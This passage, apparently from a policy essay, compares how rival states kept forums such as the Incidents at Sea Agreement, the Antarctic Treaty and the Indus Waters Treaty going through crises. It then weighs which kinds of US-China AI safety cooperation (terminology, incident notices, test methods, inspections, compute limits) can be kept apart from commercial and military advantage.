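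The reviews also changed what the navies did. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. Lehman ran one of the two navies, so he was not a neutral judge. Incidents also continued, and a book review from the Naval Historical Foundation (2018) mentions more than 300 reportable ones since 1972 between the United States and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies.

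Sending complaints through naval attachés rather than foreign ministries seems to have helped. A Khabarhub review (2026) of Winkler's book reports that he considers this channel and the annual meetings essential to the agreement's durability. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) also credits the decision to have naval officers rather than career diplomats manage the agreement. Officers who may soon have to sail near each other have a practical reason to stay on the subject.

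The reviews continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The U.S. Naval Institute reported that two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close over an American destroyer in the Baltic on 12 April 2016. The navies held their review in Moscow eight weeks later, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. The two sides did not meet in 2020, which the U.S. Navy attributes to the pandemic, but they met again in 2021. It is unclear whether they have held a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In February 2026 the two countries restored a separate high-level military channel that had been suspended since 2021 (The Washington Times, 2026).

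### When governments chose to link

Before attending the naval review in 1980, the United States had shelved a much bigger agreement because of the same invasion. In June 1979, President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed the SALT II treaty, which would have capped the number of long-range missile launchers and bombers on each side. On 3 January 1980, about a week after Soviet troops took Kabul, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

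Shelving the SALT II treaty was retaliation for Afghanistan, but Carter gave up less than it appeared. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority, and both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986 anyway. The naval review needed no vote. This difference fits Musgrave's argument that a leader's independence at home affects whether he can refuse to link one issue to another. Even if Carter had wanted to keep arms control separate from Afghanistan, he probably could not have persuaded enough senators to separate them.

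Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made linkage a general policy. In February 1969 Nixon wrote to his senior officials that Soviet leaders could not expect cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another. He and Kissinger then delayed the start of nuclear arms talks, hoping for Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. The talks opened that November, although little of this help had come.

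In May 1972, two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, which Soviet ships were using. Soviet leaders could have applied Nixon's own policy of linkage and cancelled the summit, but Brezhnev went ahead with it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed at the summit, therefore exists partly because Moscow declined to link it to Vietnam.

Kissinger also found that he couldn't stop others from linking issues. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration, especially for Soviet Jews. Kissinger opposed this, but his years of arguing that issues were connected made it hard for him to insist that trade and emigration were separate. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement in January 1975.

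### Antarctica during the Falklands War

Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands from April to June 1982. They also claimed overlapping parts of Antarctica, and both were parties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. The treaty bans military bases and manoeuvres south of 60 degrees south, and all the fighting took place north of that line. It leaves ownership undecided, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Each government could therefore keep its claim without having to defend it against the other.

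In June 1982, the month the Falklands War ended, the Antarctic Treaty's fourteen voting members, including Argentina and Britain, met in Wellington to discuss oil and minerals. A British minister told parliament in July that they had drawn up a procedure for future talks but had not reached an agreement (Hansard, 1982). They met again in January 1983 without reaching conclusions, and the minister said he hoped the talks would continue in Canberra and Bonn (Hansard, 1983). Neither of his answers mentioned the Falklands. The talks produced a mining convention in 1988, but it never took effect, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining.

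In an April 1982 assessment in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, American officials put the chance of Argentine action in the Antarctic during the Falklands War at no more than one in ten, unless heavy naval losses drove Argentina to retaliate wherever it could. Argentina took no action there even after a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* on 2 May, killing 323 people.

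The assessment listed several restraints on Argentina, including the strong opposition an attack would provoke from the 24 other parties to the treaty, among them the Soviet Union. A treaty between Britain and Argentina alone could not have provided this restraint. An attack would have turned a dispute with one country into a dispute with every country that worked in Antarctica, just when Argentina needed diplomatic support.

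NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* explains that the treaty's voting members make every decision by consensus. A 1980s Heritage Foundation paper, *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling*, credited this rule with keeping out the East-West and North-South quarrels that dominated the United Nations. The paper was written to oppose UN involvement, which left little reason to dwell on the rule's drawbacks. A member that can't be outvoted has less reason to bring allies, but it can also block any decision. Antarctica was also easy to insulate because it has no permanent population and nobody had found minerals worth the cost of extracting. As of 2024, the 29 voting members included rivals such as Argentina and Britain, the United States and China, and Russia and Ukraine.

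### The Indus treaty and its limits

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank brokered, in 1960. India got the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin, and Pakistan got the three western ones, which reach it through territory that India controls. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if they use the natural flow and store very little water. A commissioner from each country handles routine business and exchanges data with the other. A neutral expert can decide certain technical questions, and a court of arbitration can hear disputes.

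India and Pakistan honoured the Indus Waters Treaty through three wars, as Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) notes. The outside experts' findings also didn't follow alliances. In 2007 a Swiss engineer approved most of India's design for the Baglihar dam but ordered some changes that Pakistan had wanted. In 2013 a court of arbitration let India divert water for another plant, Kishenganga, but required it to leave a minimum flow for Pakistan.

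On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day the Indian cabinet's security committee put the Indus Waters Treaty in "abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism" (quoted in Khan 2026, *The river in between*). India linked the treaty to the wider dispute both to retaliate for the attack and to bargain, since it set a condition for restoring the treaty. The two countries fought for four days in May.

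Pakistan went to court, and on 31 August 2026 the arbitrators ruled unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force. The court considered and rejected grounds including sovereignty, terrorism, climate change and armed conflict, according to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*. It also limited how high India could build parts of the Ratle dam until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision. *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026) gives July 2027 as the due date for that decision, but The Indian Express reports that the expert's process stopped after India's announcement.

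India, which had never taken part in the proceedings, replied that the court had no jurisdiction and that the ruling would have no effect on its projects. It objected that a neutral expert and a court could not both consider the same dams. The World Bank, which appointed the expert and the court's chairman in 2022, had itself warned that this overlap posed "practical and legal challenges". The overlap gave India a respectable legal reason to ignore the court, though it didn't cause the abeyance.

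In November 2026 a Pakistani minister visiting New Delhi said he would discuss the Indus Waters Treaty if India invited him, while India's foreign ministry said there was "absolutely no change" in its position (The New Indian Express, *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty*). The chairman of Pakistan's Senate said any attempt to block or divert Pakistan's share of the water would be an act of war (Arab News, *Pakistan won't allow water to be used as 'instrument of geopolitical pressure'*, 2026). Water has become a new issue in the rivalry, much as Dreyer's theory of issue spirals would predict, and experts can no longer treat it as a question of how much water a dam may hold.

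### The Arctic Council's narrow remit

A forum might try to protect itself by leaving the most dangerous subject out of its remit. The Arctic Council's founding declaration of 1996, for example, excludes military security, and its eight members work on matters such as pollution, sustainable development and search and rescue. Expert working groups do most of this work under the supervision of senior officials, and foreign ministers usually meet in public every two years. Russia gained recognition as a leading Arctic power, and the other members gained access to research from Russia's coastline, which makes up about half of the Arctic total.

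In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven members of the Arctic Council suspended their participation, although nothing had gone wrong in the council's own work. Russia held the rotating chair at the time, so continuing would have meant attending meetings under a Russian chairman. The council's remit limited the topics members could discuss, but this did not give them a reason to keep attending.

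Since then the council has partly recovered, starting with its working groups. Norway took the chair in 2023 and persuaded all eight states to let the groups resume. Contacts with Russian experts continue by video, but higher-level meetings are practically ruled out, as Russia's ambassador to Denmark explained in RTVI's *«Они на плаву, пока мы там»*. In February 2026 a Russian foreign ministry official, Vladislav Maslennikov, said the current leadership thought it too early to resume ministerial sessions, according to Sputnik's *Arctic Council Not Returning to Full-Scale Work Yet* (2026).

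By September Maslennikov was comparing the Arctic Council to a car rusting after too long in a garage (Vedomosti, *МИД описал позицию стран НАТО по работе в Арктическом совете с Россией*, 2026). He added that the other seven members, all now in NATO, still wanted to keep the council. He said Russia doesn't want to replace it either (Sputnik, *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms*, 2026). Sputnik is Russian state media and Maslennikov has an interest in blaming the West, but Norway's ambassador to Russia gives a similar account of how the working groups restarted.

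In 1980 the American navy could show its disapproval by declining lavish outings while the working meeting went ahead. The Arctic governments eventually did something similar by resuming the experts' work without the ministers' meetings, but this took about two years because they had first stopped everything.

### Climate talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, met often in 2021 to discuss cutting emissions, and announced a joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. Both governments publicised the talks heavily. The United States wanted China, the world's largest emitter, to make deeper cuts. The talks gave China some standing as a responsible power and one subject on which Washington needed its help.

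In September 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned Kerry that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. In August 2022 China suspended both the climate talks and the hotline in retaliation for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It cancelled several military meetings on the same day that it suspended the talks. The formal suspension of the talks lasted about three months, until Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Bali in November.

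The position in 2026 is worse, but for a different reason. The Trump administration has withdrawn the United States from both the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention, and sent no delegation to COP31 that November, according to ABC Color's *Presidencia de COP31 defiende rol constructivo de China* (2026). The United States is staying away because its government rejects the purpose of the talks. Its relations with China have improved, and during the conference Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen that they would increase supplies of oil products. *Beyond political cycles* (张, 2026) reported in October that Chinese and American experts still argue for working together on climate and AI, but little remains for official climate talks to coordinate.

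The multilateral climate talks have continued without the United States. In June China's environment minister said that the absence of individual countries would not stop the talks or even slow them down, according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). China sent its vice-president to COP31, and the conference's president of negotiations, Australia's Chris Bowen, praised its constructive attitude. A forum with many members can survive the loss of one great power, though it may achieve less. China expressed "disappointment" with the outcome, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026).

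### How the five compare

| Arrangement | Shock and linkage route | Did work continue? | Did findings cut across alliances? | Did disputes inside it stay inside? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | Afghanistan, 1979: officials considered retaliation | Yes | No rulings, but each navy acted on the other's complaints | Yes | Unclear since 2022 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Falklands War, 1982: possible retaliation | Yes | No rulings on blame | Yes | In force |
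| Indus Waters Treaty | Kashmir attack, 2025: retaliation and bargaining | Until 2025 | Yes | Until 2025 | India refuses to apply it |
| Arctic Council | Ukraine, 2022: retaliation, with allies acting together | Only among experts, after a pause | No rulings on blame | Yes | Experts meet, mostly by video |
| US-China climate talks | Taiwan visit, 2022: retaliation | No, for about three months | No rulings | Yes | United States has left the UN climate talks |

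In all five cases, the shock came from outside the forum, and the main danger was retaliation. The forums' own disputes rarely caused trouble elsewhere, but most of the forums never ruled against a member. Only the Indus treaty lets outsiders rule on disputes. Those outsiders were fair, but they could not stop a government that wanted to retaliate for something else. An AI body that investigates incidents would resemble the Indus court more than the naval reviews, so the good results in the last test are less encouraging for AI than they look.

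Privacy seems to help, since the naval reviews took place out of public view and the climate talks did not. A government can make a public statement by suspending a famous forum. But a near-copy of the naval agreement shows that privacy isn't enough.

In 1998 the United States and China signed their own agreement on military safety at sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American side avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War, but borrowed many provisions from the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. Like that agreement, it provides for annual meetings whose details stay private. China cancelled these meetings in August 2022. Separate talks on defence policy resumed in January 2024 after a two-year suspension (Stars and Stripes, 2024), and the maritime meetings resumed that spring. The two militaries met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according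 to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That same week, Washington moved to tighten chip controls, although relations between the two leaders were unusually warm.

### The leverage explanation

Similar rules survived one rivalry but not the other. A sceptic could argue that the rules hardly matter, and that forums survive only where neither side can gain leverage by closing them.

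Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government would lose 1 unit of benefit by closing a forum and its rival would lose 4. The government's threat to close the forum is believable, and the rival might give up something worth nearly 4 to get the forum back. If each side would lose 4, the threat is much less believable, because the government making it would lose as much as its rival.

The two naval agreements fit this fairly well. American and Soviet ships followed each other around the world, so both navies would have lost about equally if the rules had lapsed. American warships patrol near China much more often than Chinese warships patrol near the United States, so rules that make encounters safer also make safer the American patrols that Beijing objects to. Chinese leaders could therefore expect Washington to miss the meetings more than they would. The climate talks also fit, because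 Biden had made climate a priority and China knew it. In the Antarctic, an attack would have brought Argentina many new opponents and no obvious way to put pressure on Britain.

The Indus treaty is a problem for the explanation that forums survive only where there is no leverage. India, the upstream state, fought Pakistan in 1965, 1971 and 1999 without suspending the treaty. Pakistan had more to lose, since about 80% of its irrigated farmland depended on the basin's rivers by 2025. If the explanation were right, the treaty should have failed decades earlier.

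India could always have withheld data on river flows, which Pakistan needs, so it had some leverage even if it had nowhere to store the water. A defender of the explanation could reply that this leverage was still small, and India's work after the abeyance to increase reservoir capacity at two plants does suggest that it wanted more control than it had. But if every surviving forum counts as proof that leverage must have been small, no case could count against the explanation. To test it, someone would have to estimate the leverage before knowing whether the forum survived.

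The other seven members of the Arctic Council suspended its work after Russia invaded Ukraine because they did not want to treat Russia as a normal partner. They can hardly have expected Russia to leave Ukraine in order to get the working groups back. Governments also close forums to express disapproval, so a forum may be closed even when closing it gives them no leverage.

The leverage explanation is probably still right that a forum is safer when its members would lose roughly equal amounts from its closure. An agreement's text can't make those losses equal by itself. A channel for AI incident warnings would have this advantage if each side's systems were about equally dangerous to the other. Otherwise, the side that depended more on the warnings would face the political hold-up that Carnegie describes.

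### Whether methods carry over from one dispute to another

Even a forum that survives may not teach its members much about other disputes. Owsiak and Mitchell (2025), in *Conflict management as an insular strategy?*, studied whether pairs of countries carry their ways of settling one kind of dispute over to another. They examined whether a pair's past use of a method, and its past success with that method, affected how the pair handled later disputes. They used data from the Issue Correlates of War project, which records governments' competing claims to land, rivers and maritime areas and their attempts to settle them. They concentrated on pairs with two or more simultaneous claims over different issues, such as a river and a piece of territory.

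Countries mostly learned within one kind of issue. For example, how a pair had managed river claims influenced how it managed later river claims much more than how it managed land claims. Countries also learned more from less demanding methods, such as negotiation and non-binding help from outsiders, than from binding ones such as arbitration. Past success with a method did not generally make a pair more likely to use it again, which is rather surprising if these countries were learning what works.

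Owsiak and Mitchell attribute this to each issue having its own community of specialists. Their earlier work found that states do handle the issues differently, favouring bilateral negotiation and arbitration for land, non-binding help from third parties for rivers, and multilateral negotiation and legal processes for maritime claims (Owsiak and Mitchell 2017).

Treaty obligations may explain part of the result. A treaty may require two countries to use the same procedure for every river dispute, as the Indus treaty does, and they would then repeat it whether or not they had learned anything. The study also examines methods rather than hostility, so it doesn't show whether a crisis over land makes governments walk out of talks about a river. India's water experts were a separate community with decades of experience, but the cabinet's security committee overruled that arrangement in a day.

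The result suggests that procedures from other fields won't transfer to AI unless someone deliberately brings them over. The United States and Russia have long experience of inspecting missiles, and nuclear states have even considered sharing safety devices for their weapons, but most of the people who know how to do this don't negotiate about AI. A few early successes also might not be enough to make governments use an AI forum again.

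### The forums that disappeared

The five arrangements can't show how often insulation works, because they are famous cases with contrasting results, not a random sample of the forums that rivals have tried. Failed forums stop meeting and issuing reports, so they are easy to miss.

The historical record can overstate how often forums between rivals survive. Suppose rivals set up 20 forums, of which 10 last and 10 collapse. If half of the collapsed ones leave so few traces that nobody studies them, a historian will find 10 survivors and 5 failures, a survival rate of 67% instead of 50%. The record can also understate survival, because suspensions make the news and quiet annual meetings between naval officers usually don't.

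Insulation would look nearly hopeless if the comparison used nuclear agreements and talks instead of the navies and Antarctica. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Russia later suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. All their other nuclear arms control treaties had by then expired or never come into force, according to *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. New START expired on 5 February 2026, the same day the United States announced the restored military channel, as RBC's *В США заявили о возобновлении диалога с военными России на высоком уровне* reported. Regular talks among the five recognised nuclear powers stopped after the invasion of Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake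 of the Russia-Ukraine War*.

Linkage ended only some of those agreements. Others expired as planned or failed over accusations of cheating on the weapons they covered. But unlike the arrangements with the best records, they dealt directly with military strength. The naval agreement did not require either side to give up ships, and the Antarctic Treaty covered a place where neither Britain nor Argentina could win the Falklands War. Rivals may be able to insulate mainly the subjects on which neither expects to gain a decisive advantage.

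## Whether AI safety can be separated from commercial and military advantage

Rival states found it much easier to keep distress calls at sea separate from their rivalry than to do the same with missile limits. AI safety likewise includes some subjects that are easier to separate and some that are harder, and no procedure can stop a safety technique from also having commercial or military value.

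Rivals do share an interest in safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI, and suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. However, it claims only that "certain" safety advances bring little competitive edge. The comparison also leaves out military rivalry, since Boeing and Airbus don't have to plan for a war with each other.

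### Three overlaps

Some safety techniques make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. They use the method to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models better at ordinary tasks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that the method can instil Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as American values.

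RAND also describes a less direct overlap in interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. In a few cases, this research has inspired designs that were more efficient but no safer. Greater efficiency most helps developers who are short of chips, as many Chinese developers are under American export controls. A shared discovery can therefore help one side more than the other, even if both receive it at the same time.

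Sharing test results can reveal what a model can do. A government that warns that its new model can break into protected servers also tells rivals that it has a model with that ability. The testing method may be more valuable than the result. To find out the worst a model could do, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use also work outside the test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Sharing that technique for safety testing before it was widely known would also have helped rivals improve their own models' performance.

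Limits on chips or training can both protect the public and slow down a competitor. Suppose state A's largest training run used 10 units of computing power and state B's used 4. If both agree to a cap of 10, A can't train anything larger while B catches up. If they freeze their stocks of chips instead, A probably keeps its lead. The two limits might reduce the danger equally, in which case the choice between them would only affect who stays ahead.

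Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States explicitly designed its chip controls to preserve its advantage in AI. Beijing therefore has a reason to doubt any American proposal to limit chips for safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead negotiations on a ban on AI training above a threshold, backed by monitoring of chip production and use. The ban would bind both countries, but they would enter it from different positions in AI.

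### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues tried to identify where cooperation would be least dangerous by considering four risks. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets that aren't about AI. For example, a study of AI attacks on a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. It could also let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

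They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Verification means checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software. Evaluations are methods for measuring what models can do and how safe they are.

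| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

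Protocols can be separated fairly well from commercial and military advantage because they mostly record what everyone already knows, and so can verification, because it can be limited to confirming or refuting a specific claim. An inspector might check whether a developer trained a model on a given set of data without finding out what else the developer used. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

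Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas for cooperation, though they don't advise against working on the other two. The ratings are their own judgements, and they did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. None of the sixteen ratings is worse than moderate, which may matter more than the order of the areas.

The good rating for verification applies to research, however, and using the results could be much harder. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also learn about the chips' weaknesses and the building's security. A state that helped design the checking system might have left itself a backdoor for faking compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people who find flaws, which would help against backdoors but would not limit what inspectors learn.

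Protocols pose their own problem because states and companies use standards to favour themselves. To prevent favouritism, WTO rules require countries to use international standards rather than domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this requirement provided a pretext for making foreign companies in China follow standards that Chinese participants had largely pushed through the ITU. They regard such misuse as the exception.

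Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. Some of these papers are on safety, although most American safety research has no foreign co-author. Unlike officials in a multilateral body, academics can often choose a subject without considering how it would affect their country's lead.

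### What Chinese and American documents have in common

Cooperation also requires the two sides to mean roughly the same thing by safety. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They sorted 430 passages from these documents by risk and governance method, and graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

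The documents overlapped strongly on the risks of unreliable systems and of users not being told enough about how a system works. They overlapped moderately on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, systems that break down in unfamiliar conditions, and systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, and weakly only on privacy. They agreed less on what to do. They agreed strongly on using AI itself to improve safety and on bringing companies, experts and officials together. They agreed moderately on model evaluations, outside audits, watermarks and registration, and weakly on liability, risk assessments, information disclosure, and controls on data and computing power.

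Most of this fits the idea that agreement is easiest where little advantage is at stake. Both governments want products that work, and neither gives up a military lead by telling users how a recommendation system chooses what to show them. Disclosure and limits on computing power affect the rivalry more directly. But rivalry can't explain the weak overlap on privacy and liability, which have much more to do with domestic law.

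Even where their documents overlap, China and the United States may mean different things. An early version of a safety benchmark from a Chinese state-linked think tank listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much more a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon than the internet already did. A model could pass the first kind of test by refusing to print a recipe but fail the second by helping a chemist fix a failed experiment. Two honest laboratories could then reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and each government would be tempted to call the other's conclusion political.

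The comparison is already dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and the American side relies heavily on the Biden order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. They graded the overlap by their own judgement, and two authors settled disagreements by discussion.

They recommend that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and how to keep advanced models away from criminals and other non-state groups. The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is already a concern in both countries' documents. Standards bodies would discuss reliability and robustness as matters of commercial product safety and leave out national security. Track 2 dialogues, in which experts talk without representing their governments, could exchange lessons about registering models and setting computing thresholds.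 This division would let talks about reliable products continue if talks about dangerous capabilities broke down.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States shared a sensitive safety technology with a rival when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

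RAND adds that American and Soviet specialists had dealt with each other before. The United States had no comparable history with China or Pakistan, which impeded cooperation with both, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials also worried that if Pakistan had better locks, it would keep its weapons closer to launch, which could increase the overall danger.

A safety measure can increase total risk if it encourages people to use a dangerous technology more. Suppose a lock halves the chance of an accident on each day a weapon is ready to fire, but its owner then keeps the weapon ready on three times as many days. The total risk rises by half. RAND applies the same reasoning to AI by comparing safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. An army that trusts its AI more may put it in charge of more tasks, including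 some it still does badly.

How serious this is depends on how much the safeguard changes the rival's behaviour. If the rival would have deployed the system just as widely without the safeguard, the safeguard halves the risk. Withholding it would then leave the rival's system more dangerous for everyone, including the country that withheld it.

RAND concludes that American and Chinese specialists should get to know each other now, even in meetings with no ambitious goal, so that cooperation is possible later. It considers risk management procedures and incident reporting safer subjects than technical research. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. RAND partly accepts the argument that secrecy is pointless because Chinese researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway,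 but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

Three countries are too few to show how much earlier contact mattered compared with their other differences. The analogy also makes AI safety look easier to separate from capability than it is. A permissive action link did not make a bomb more powerful, but reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the model itself, and developers can't share the safety part separately.

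### Weighing safety gains against capability gains

One response is to accept that safety work can also bring commercial or military advantage, and to ask which effect is larger. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, takes this view. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that each country should make its own systems safer for its own reasons, while the two share some of what they learn about threats and testing. If a technique made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he would probably want even an adversary to use it.

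Sheehan admits that learning to test for a capability is sometimes close to learning to build it. He wants negotiators to watch this risk closely and to discuss testing more broadly when the details are too risky. He also wants to rule out trading looser chip controls for more Chinese work on safety. He thinks China's effort under such a deal would be half-hearted, and that the United States should walk away if looser controls were all China wanted. This would keep chips out of the negotiation, but the techniques under discussion would still have commercial and military value.

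Nobody can reliably produce the two percentages the test requires. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore improve a model's safety score just by making the model bigger.

More recent work suggests that whether AI safety can be separated from commercial and military advantage depends on who does the scoring. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 models with usable results, even though those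 five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

The correlation between models' R-Judge results and their scores on a test of general knowledge depended on how R-Judge was scored. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. When the R-Judge score gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, the correlation was 0.71. When the same answers from the same models were scored only on how often they recognised safe records as safe, it fell to 0.16. An American official could use the first score to call a technique mostly capability, and a Chinese official could use the second to call it mostly safety.

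The results also depended on sample size. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of -0.64 between two kinds of safety across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Governments deciding whether to share a new technique would probably have results from only a few models, and would want to decide before it was widely used.

The effect of safety work on capabilities is no easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested fixes for ten kinds of unwanted model behaviour, but checked for side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. It warns that the fixes may have harmed other capabilities. By the same reasoning, they could have improved some, and an improvement in hacking would matter a great deal to a government.

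Other evidence is more favourable to Sheehan. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. Training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from general progress alone. At least some techniques therefore improve safety much more than capability, and Sheehan's test may be good enough to identify them. The test is least useful when a technique improves both by similar amounts, which is also when rivals are most likely to disagree.

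Two problems would remain even with perfect measurements. A 2% gain in capability may be worth more to one country than to the other, as when a more efficient design helps a country that is short of chips. And to track the balance closely, each side would have to test the technique on its best models and report the results, which would show its rival how good those models are.

### Subjects from most to least separable

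How easily a safety issue can be separated from commercial and military advantage depends mainly on what governments must reveal to cooperate on it and how much the outcome could change who is ahead. By these criteria, terminology is the easiest to separate, followed by incident notices, test methods, model inspection and finally limits on compute.

Governments can agree on terminology while sharing almost no secrets. They can define "AI incident" or "dangerous capability" without describing any model they own. Shared definitions also prevent some disputes, such as the one between the two honest laboratories. A definition may later decide who has to report an incident, and a country may push for wording that suits its own companies. But failing to get its preferred wording rarely reduces a country's lead by much.

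An incident notice shows that something went wrong and, usually, that someone's system was capable of it. The sender can leave out how the system did it and how the developer built the system, and still give a rival a warning it can act on. The main danger is that the rival treats the notice as a confession. Incident notices are harder to separate from commercial and military advantage than terminology is, because they concern real systems, but easier than test methods, because the recipient learns less about building a better model from a short warning.

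Test methods vary so much that giving them a single rank is slightly misleading. Methods for checking whether a model gives false or biased answers are probably easier to share than a detailed account of a cyber incident. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking can pass on specialist knowledge and ways of getting more out of a model, and they give a developer who wants that capability a score to aim for. Governments could share the first kind of test widely and discuss the second only in general terms, as Sheehan suggests.

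Model inspection is harder because the inspected country can't fully control what the inspector learns. An inspection can be limited to checking a single claim, and some proposed devices would check how chips are being used without revealing much about the chips. Bucknall and colleagues say such methods are at an early stage of development. Until they work, inspection means giving a rival access to a model or a data centre. Inspectors can be punished under confidentiality rules for passing on secrets, but they will still have learned them.

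Limits on compute are the hardest safety measures to separate from commercial and military advantage, because compute is itself the source of that advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes safety rules, such as mandatory testing, from direct limits on capability. A country can follow a testing rule and still try to win the race, but a limit on compute restricts how fast it can develop AI. Better verification would help, since measuring the compute used in a training run probably doesn't improve anyone's models, but it would not settle where to set the limit or who should give up more to meet it. Governments would probably have to negotiate those questions together with trade and security, and could then leave a separate body to check whether each side was complying.

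## How AI forums have fared under rivalry between the United States and China

AI forums have mostly dealt with subjects that are easier to separate from the rivalry. Since 2023, governments have used them to agree on general principles, compare ways of testing models and, most recently, promise to warn each other about incidents. No forum has yet had to decide whose system caused an incident or whether a state broke a commitment, so their record is mostly evidence on the first test, whether rivals keep working together when relations get worse.

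### Who signed what

The United States and China both took part in the first AI summit despite their dispute over chips. In October 2023 the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Two weeks later, a Chinese vice-minister attended the summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

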